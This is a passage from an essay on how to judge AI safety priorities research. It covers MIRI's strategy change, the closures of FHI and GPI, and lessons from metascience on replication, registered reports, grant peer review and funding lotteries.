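The reviewers' condition now looks likely to be met. Companies build their best systems with deep learning, and current forecasts put transformative AI well before 2036. This supports the reviewers' doubts about timing, but we would also expect it if MIRI had been right about the theory and too slow to finish it.

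In January 2024 MIRI announced a new strategy that made public communication and policy its top priority. MIRI explained in its April newsletter that it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. It would still support some technical research, though a member of its communications team later described the amount of alignment work as "much less than before". According to Longterm Wiki, MIRI had acknowledged that its primary research initiative had "largely failed".

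MIRI publicly changed its mind, which is to its credit. But one group's failure is weak evidence about whether a problem can be solved. Suppose a funder had given even odds that a theory of safe AI was achievable in time, and thought MIRI had a 20% chance of finding it if it was. MIRI's failure should lower the funder's probability only from 50% to 44%. A funder that had thought MIRI very likely to find an achievable theory should lower its probability much more.

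### Comparisons that few people made

These institutes were supposed to help people choose priorities, but one complaint is that few people compared the options. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, a 2020 essay by someone who had run the effective altruism community in London for four years, scores the movement out of ten on five kinds of research. It gives 5 to basic investigations of different causes, 6 to practical work on how to influence the long-term future, 2 to research for people with political power or media influence instead of money, 1 to research on aid beyond what trials can test, and 0 to research on priorities under different ethical views. The scores add up to 14 out of 50.

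The essay's explanations are more useful than its scores. A foundation that does research can act on its findings immediately, whereas an independent group must also persuade others to use them. Let's Fund, an independent group, did useful research but struggled to show that it had influenced any funding. Organisations also tend to stop comparing causes once they have picked one. FHI and 80,000 Hours both turned increasingly to AI. When priorities research reaches a firm conclusion, its best researchers may therefore leave to work on the cause they have chosen.

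Rethink Priorities later quantified the complaint in *Doing Prioritization Better* by estimating how many people at ten organisations compared projects within one cause, such as two malaria programmes, how many compared whole causes, and how many compared particular projects across causes. GPI did most of the work comparing whole causes, so the last column recalculates the shares without it.

| What the researchers compare | Full-time staff | Share | Share without GPI |
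|---|---|---|---|
| Projects within one cause | 198.1 | 89% | 96% |
| Causes | 19.5 | 9% | 2% |
| Projects across causes | 3.95 | 2% | 2% |

These classifications are rough. The estimate counts all 32 full-time equivalents at the Centre for the Governance of AI as people who compare projects, though much of their work is research on governance itself. Leaving them out lowers the first share only to 88%. Rethink Priorities has a stake in the result, because one of its own teams did about three quarters of the work in the smallest category. GPI generally did not rank causes by name, so even the 9% may be too high.

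A lopsided split may be reasonable. People can compare two malaria programmes using the same data and the same measure of health, but comparing either one with AI safety requires difficult moral judgments. For a funder that has already chosen AI safety, the choice between interpretability and control falls within one cause. The small shares matter more to someone still unsure whether AI is the right cause.

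Coefficient Giving tried putting priorities researchers inside a foundation, where they would not need to find an audience. Its Cause Prioritization team worked on global catastrophic risks until the foundation wound it down in 2025. The team's former lead wrote on a forum that it had "never really achieved product-market fit". Grantmakers in each area had more expertise and better contacts than the team did. The team helped with assorted projects and methods of grant evaluation, but managers did not think it was on course to answer their most important questions about strategy. A similar team worked better in global health, where researchers could study new literatures and build quantitative models.

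This is stronger evidence than anything in the record of the Oxford institutes, because the people the research was meant to help judged it not worth its cost. But it counts only against having a separate team make the comparisons, which the grantmakers may make themselves.

### Why closure says little about failure

FHI's closure had little to do with what it had concluded. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. Getting a small grant into FHI's account had once taken 308 emails after the funder and the university had both approved it. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason for the closure was a lack of capacity to manage FHI.

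Former staff disagree about who was to blame for FHI's closure. Sandberg says bureaucracy slowly suffocated the institute, though he accepts that FHI neglected university politics. In a forum discussion started by Pablo (2024), a former manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, guessed that the largest cause was Bostrom's poor handling of the faculty. On either account, an institute with weaker ideas might have survived if it had handled its administration better.

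GPI closed at the end of July 2025, and its own history gives no reason. Ough had noted that GPI got on better than FHI with the same faculty because its work looked more like ordinary academic research, so FHI's troubles don't explain the closure. The last grants to GPI on Open Philanthropy's list date from October 2023 and were for operating costs. GPI may have run short of money, but Open Philanthropy may also have paid in advance, or GPI's leaders may have wanted to do something else.

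An organisation can close even after it has succeeded. The Future of Humanity Institute meant for others to take up its topics, and its closing statement said that AI companies and government agencies now work on questions that once barely survived in a philosophy department. Sandberg was glad that it had not become an organisation that exists only to continue, which is close to what Peter Hurford feared in the meta trap. MIRI, by contrast, is still open but gave up on the research that had been its main purpose.

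### Why influence says little about benefit

FHI's influence is easier to establish than its benefit. A project connected with FHI produced the claim that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. Sandberg calls this claim widely cited and misunderstood. A misunderstood figure can influence many people and leave them worse informed.

*Superintelligence* may have hastened the danger it described if it helped persuade Sam Altman and Elon Musk that careful people should build powerful AI first. Altman called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk, and in 2015 he and Musk helped found OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had worked at FHI, later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anyone who thinks this method mainly sped up the race would count the connection against FHI. A list of famous readers and alumni is therefore consistent with FHI having either reduced or increased the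 risk.

Credit is also difficult to divide when two groups could have had the same effect. Suppose a donor started funding AI safety after hearing about it from both FHI and MIRI, but hearing from either would have been enough. The donor would still have given if one of the groups had been absent, but not if both had been. This is the reverse of Shah's example, in which Alice needed all five organisations and each could claim the whole result.

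Economists can divide the credit using the Shapley value, which averages what each group adds on arrival over every order in which the groups could have arrived. FHI comes first in half of the orders and adds the whole gift, and it adds nothing in the other half, so it gets half the credit. In Shah's example each organisation gets a fifth. The shares always add up to the total. But a funder considering another grant to FHI still needs to know what the grant would add while MIRI is there, and in the example with FHI and MIRI it would add nothing.

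It is easier to tell who deserves credit for neglected work than whether the work is useful. Hardly anyone else was likely to write "Logical Induction" in 2016, so MIRI can claim nearly all the credit for it, but the reviewers doubted whether it would help anyone building AI.

Finally, all three bodies are well known, and judging a kind of work by its famous examples leads to survivorship bias, because it includes the groups that wrote a bestseller or attracted a large donor and misses those that left no trace. Suppose funders gave 20 groups $5 million each, and one produced a book worth $50 million while the rest produced nothing. The funders would have lost half their money overall, even though the famous group returned ten times its funding.

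FHI's researchers studied a related bias, which they called the "anthropic shadow". People may underestimate some catastrophes because nobody survives the worst ones to record them. Evidence about obscure research groups is easier to recover. A funder could find out what became of every grant it made for priorities research in 2015, including the ones its staff have forgotten.

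## What research on research has achieved

The effects of priorities research are hard to measure. People who study science itself have an easier task because they can count how many published findings hold up when someone repeats the work. Their field, called meta-research or metascience, covers how scientists do research, how journals decide what to publish and how funders choose projects. A study of grant panels in medicine is meta-level work in the same sense as a study of AI safety priorities.

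### Who has paid for it

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, was the most active early private funder of metascience. The Arnolds wanted to fund social programmes that evidence showed to work. In 2012 they learned that other researchers could not repeat a well-known psychology result, and began to worry that much of the evidence they relied on might be wrong. The foundation's research director later made more than $60 million in metascience grants.

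The grants included $5.25 million to start the Center for Open Science in Virginia, about $4.9 million for a centre at Stanford and $1.24 million to bring Ben Goldacre, a doctor who campaigned for drug companies to publish all their trials, to Oxford. The director also wrote about the failures, including a $545,630 grant for a website meant to hold everything known about each drug trial. The three groups involved disagreed about how to build it and never finished anything very useful.

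Governments began to set up their own metascience bodies later. RAND's *Supporting the UK Metascience Unit* describes Britain as the first country to set up a metascience unit inside government, in 2024. The unit started with £10 million to spend up to 2027, according to Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age*. Its budget for 2026 to 2030 is £49 million, according to *UK Metascience Unit* by UKRI, Britain's largest public research funder. That is about £12 million a year, so the unit would pay for itself if it made £1 billion of yearly research spending 1.2% more productive. In the United States, the National Science Foundation announced an Office of Metascience in September 2026.

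### Repeating published studies

The Arnold Foundation set aside $250,000 of its first grant to the Center for Open Science for a project to repeat 100 psychology experiments from leading journals. Only 39% of the new results matched the originals, according to The New York Times (2026). Brian Nosek, who led the project, told the foundation that without its money the team would have finished perhaps a few dozen experiments, and people could have disputed the results. Although he was thanking a donor, his account of what the grant added is more specific than any the Oxford institutes left. The project cost little because 270 authors and 86 volunteers gave their time.

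Replication was harder in cancer biology. The team planned to repeat work from 50 papers but completed only 23, partly because no paper described its methods fully enough to start without asking the original laboratory. Fewer than half of the results were replicated. Where the team could compare effect sizes, the new effect was on average 85% smaller. Drug companies had already found similar problems. Amgen could reproduce only 6 of 53 academic findings, even though it hoped to develop drugs from them.

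The largest project, SCORE, began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the American military's research agency, and involved 865 researchers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports the project's attempts to repeat findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers held up, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the old one. The typical correlation fell from 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, to 0.10, which accounts for about 1%.

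The 49% depends on the definition of success, and the rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions. The researchers also repeated only positive findings, which are more likely than others to be overestimates produced by chance, and they chose papers that were feasible to repeat. A failed repetition doesn't prove the original wrong, since the two studies may have differed in an important way. But most of the new studies were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time, so small samples explain little of the shortfall.

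SCORE also tested whether different analysts get the same result from the same data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, using methods they chose within reason. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but their estimates closely matched the original only 34% of the time. A funder that pays only one analyst to estimate the value of a research agenda would not see this kind of disagreement.

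The most useful result for a funder may be that people could often predict which findings would hold up. Two groups of forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time. Suppose half of all findings hold up, and forecasters correctly judge 77% of those that do and 77% of those that don't. A laboratory would then waste half its follow-up work if it chose findings to build on at random, but 23% if it chose only from those the forecasters trusted. Three automated methods did not predict reliably, but they came from a programme that began in 2019, so they are a poor guide to what current AI could do.

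### Accepting studies before the results are known

One explanation for the failures is that journals prefer positive results, which gives researchers a reason to find them. Registered reports remove that reason. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they do the study (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022, *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*). If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the evidence fairly. Journals first offered the format in 2013, and nearly 300 offered it by the time of Chambers and Tzavella's review.

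If registered reports work, they should produce fewer positive findings. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared psychology's registered reports with a random sample of ordinary papers and found a very large difference. O'Mahony (2023) objected that the two samples were not matched by journal or topic, and paired each registered report with two similar ordinary papers in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made a smaller comparison in sport science.

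| Comparison | What it counts as positive | Registered reports | Ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | First hypothesis supported | 44% (71 papers) | 96% (152 papers) |
| O’Mahony | Average share of hypotheses at least partly supported | 46% (140 papers) | 78% (241 papers) |
| Tsai and colleagues | First hypothesis supported | 70% (10 papers) | 86% (59 papers) |
| Tsai and colleagues | All hypotheses supported | 54% (41 hypotheses) | 79% (162 hypotheses) |

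The gap runs in the same direction in all three comparisons but is largest in the first, at 52 points. The two later studies matched the papers more closely and found smaller gaps, so 52 points probably overstates the effect of the format itself. The sport science sample had only ten registered reports, so one more failure would have lowered the figure from 70% to 60%.

Journals could produce a figure like 96% without anyone cheating. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 40 are true, and their studies find support for true hypotheses 80% of the time and for false ones 5% of the time. They would get 32 correct positive results and 3 wrong ones. If journals publish all 35 positive results and one in 40 of the 65 negative ones, about 96% of the published papers will be positive, compared with 35% if journals publish everything.

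However, 32 of those 35 positive results are true, so about nine in ten should hold up when repeated with a large sample. In SCORE, about half did. Under these assumptions, journals' preferences can't explain the whole gap. Researchers may also have tried several analyses and reported the one that gave a positive result, or tested many more false hypotheses than the example assumes.

None of the comparisons can show that the format caused the difference. Chambers and Tzavella point out that researchers may use registered reports to test riskier ideas, because they know the journal will publish a failure, and that the format may attract researchers who were already careful. Some registered reports also try to replicate earlier findings that people doubted. The cancer project published its replications this way (*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*). A trial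 that randomly assigned similar studies to each format would separate the format's effect from these other explanations.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish a study's plan in advance without any promise from a journal, is a weaker reform and seems to do less. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones and did not find fewer positive results among the preregistered studies. This would be expected if the journal's promise matters more than the plan, though differences between the studies' authors could also explain it. Researchers also don't always follow their plans. The Transmitter reports an analysis in which papers matched only 60% of what their authors had registered.

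Registered reports may produce better research as well as fewer positive results. In an experiment that Chambers and Tzavella describe, 353 scientists rated registered reports much more rigorous than comparable papers, and about as novel and creative. So there is some evidence that the format makes researchers more careful, but little that it leads them to more original questions. The 2026 review *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* still calls the evidence limited.

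### How well reviewers' scores predict results

The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, has scored enough grant applications for researchers to compare the scores with what the projects later produced. *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents Li and Agha's analysis of more than 130,000 of its grants. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse (roughly the gap between an average score and one in the bottom sixth) led to 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers.

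*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang et al., 2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a gloomier conclusion. It looked only at the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20%, because few others now get funded. Within this group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in results. When a grant with above-median citations was compared with one below the median, the better-cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time.

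Both analyses can be right. Reviewers can tell a strong proposal from a weak one but have trouble ranking strong ones, which is most of what a panel with little money has to do. Even the 15% may be partly an artefact, because agencies often cut the budgets of grants they fund despite a poor score.

Reviewers also disagree with one another. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, studied 2,267 British applications and found an average correlation of 0.24 between two reviewers' scores. Averaging helps. If each pair of reviewers correlates at 0.24, the average scores of two separate panels of n people should correlate at

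0.24n / (1 + 0.24(n − 1))

which is about 0.56 for panels of four and 0.76 for panels of ten. Members of the final funding panels agreed more, at 0.38, but they had all seen the reviewers' scores first, so part of that agreement was not independent.

Thelwall and colleagues also used AI models to score the applications, and the best model's scores correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average. Secrecy rules limited the researchers to fairly small models, which received only parts of each application, so stronger models could well do better. But agreement with reviewers is a poor test if the reviewers can't predict results, and Thelwall and colleagues note that nobody has a gold standard for the quality of a proposal.

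Nearly all of this research lacks data on rejected projects, because funders only see what happens to projects they fund. Machine learning offers a way to fill this gap, since the International Conference on Learning Representations publishes its reviews of rejected papers, many of which later appear elsewhere. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, used 10,625 of these rejections to test golden tickets, which some funders have adopted. A golden ticket lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, on the theory that averaging scores screens out unusual ideas. Golden tickets might appeal to anyone who thinks, as Dan Braun does, that AI safety funding discourages ambitious work.

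Wang compared several ways of choosing a few extra papers from the rejected ones. Papers with the highest average score ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those with one unusually keen supporter. Choosing by lone support did about as well as choosing at random. This is fairly strong evidence against treating one high score as a sign of hidden quality. It is weaker evidence against golden tickets, because a reviewer with only one ticket might choose more carefully than a formula based on gaps between scores.

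The papers cover subjects close to AI safety, but citations are a doubtful measure for a safety funder. A method that makes AI models more useful may attract many citations and do nothing for safety, while a paper on one of Wei Dai's illegible problems may attract almost none. Wang's test could favour average scores simply because reviewers and later authors like the same kind of work.

### Drawing lots

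If reviewers can't rank the strong proposals, a funder can save them time by asking them only to reject proposals below a quality threshold, then choosing among the rest by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013, and the British Academy began a trial in 2022 with grants of up to £10,000.

Thomas, Barnett and Emond found in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change* that significantly more people applied once the lottery began, with a larger rise among Asian and British Asian scholars. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that more people from ethnic minorities also won grants. These results show that a lottery can change who applies, but not that the research got better. The extra applications also give the experts more proposals to check.

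*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a simple lottery treats all proposals above the threshold alike, so a proposal can lose to one that is clearly worse. A funder can avoid this by funding the clearly strongest proposals first and drawing lots only among those where it can't tell which are better.

Lotteries also let researchers measure the effect of a grant, because chance alone decides who gets the money. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used the New Zealand lottery this way in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, following 88 winners and losers for an average of 3.8 years. Priorities researchers have never had such a clean comparison for testing their advice, though a trial of 88 people can detect only a large effect.

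### What carries over to AI safety

Metascience had a clear fault to correct, an outcome to measure and many similar decisions to learn from. The choice of AI safety research priorities meets these conditions only in part.

If 96% of a journal's papers report success, the journal has a problem, whatever anyone thinks of its subject, and the problem suggests a remedy. AI safety has no comparable measure of how often researchers choose bad topics, and its critics disagree about the remedy. Better reporting wouldn't settle that disagreement, because a careful, repeatable study can still address an unimportant question.

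Safety researchers run experiments on AI models, and there is no obvious reason why they would avoid the habits that produced unreliable results in psychology. Other teams can repeat many of these experiments in days with the same code, far faster than the cancer team could breed mice. A funder could set aside 1% of its grants to repeat the experiments that its next grants depend on. For Coefficient Giving in 2026, that would be about $10 million, or 40 times what the Arnold Foundation paid towards repeating 100 psychology experiments. Funders could also promise to publish results from failed agendas, so that people choosing research topics see the failures as well as the successes.

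Researchers can measure whether a safety result can be replicated, whether it still holds on a newer model, and whether an AI company uses it, but not whether it made a catastrophe less likely. Medical funders face a milder version of this problem, because a much-cited paper may never help a patient, but they can eventually count patients who recover. A safety funder that rewards whichever intermediate result is easiest to count may end up with a lot of repeatable work on minor problems.

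A field makes large decisions, such as whether to move hundreds of people out of interpretability, only a few times, which is too few for a trial to average over. Decisions about small grants and training places are more promising to test because they are made more often. Suppose 30% of projects produce a result that another team can build on, and a better selection method would raise this to 35%. A trial would need about 1,400 projects under each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The beginners' programme SPAR, with 137 projects a round, would need about 20 rounds. If the better method raised the success rate to 50%, two rounds would be enough.

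Journals first offered registered reports in 2013, and the comparison by Scheel and colleagues used papers published up to November 2018. A safety funder that expects AI to replace human researchers in 2027 can't wait five years to learn whether a reform worked.

Some tests can be run quickly and without a measure of success. A funder could give the same 100 proposals to two separate panels and ask each to pick 20. If the panels chose at random, their lists would share four proposals on average, so an overlap of four or five would show that the choice depended almost entirely on who was on the panel. Even a large overlap would not show that the panels were right, because people with the same training can make the same mistakes. The main obstacle is finding enough panelists. If Hazell's estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide is right, two panels of four would take up between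 an eighth and a quarter of them, though researchers could fill some of the seats.
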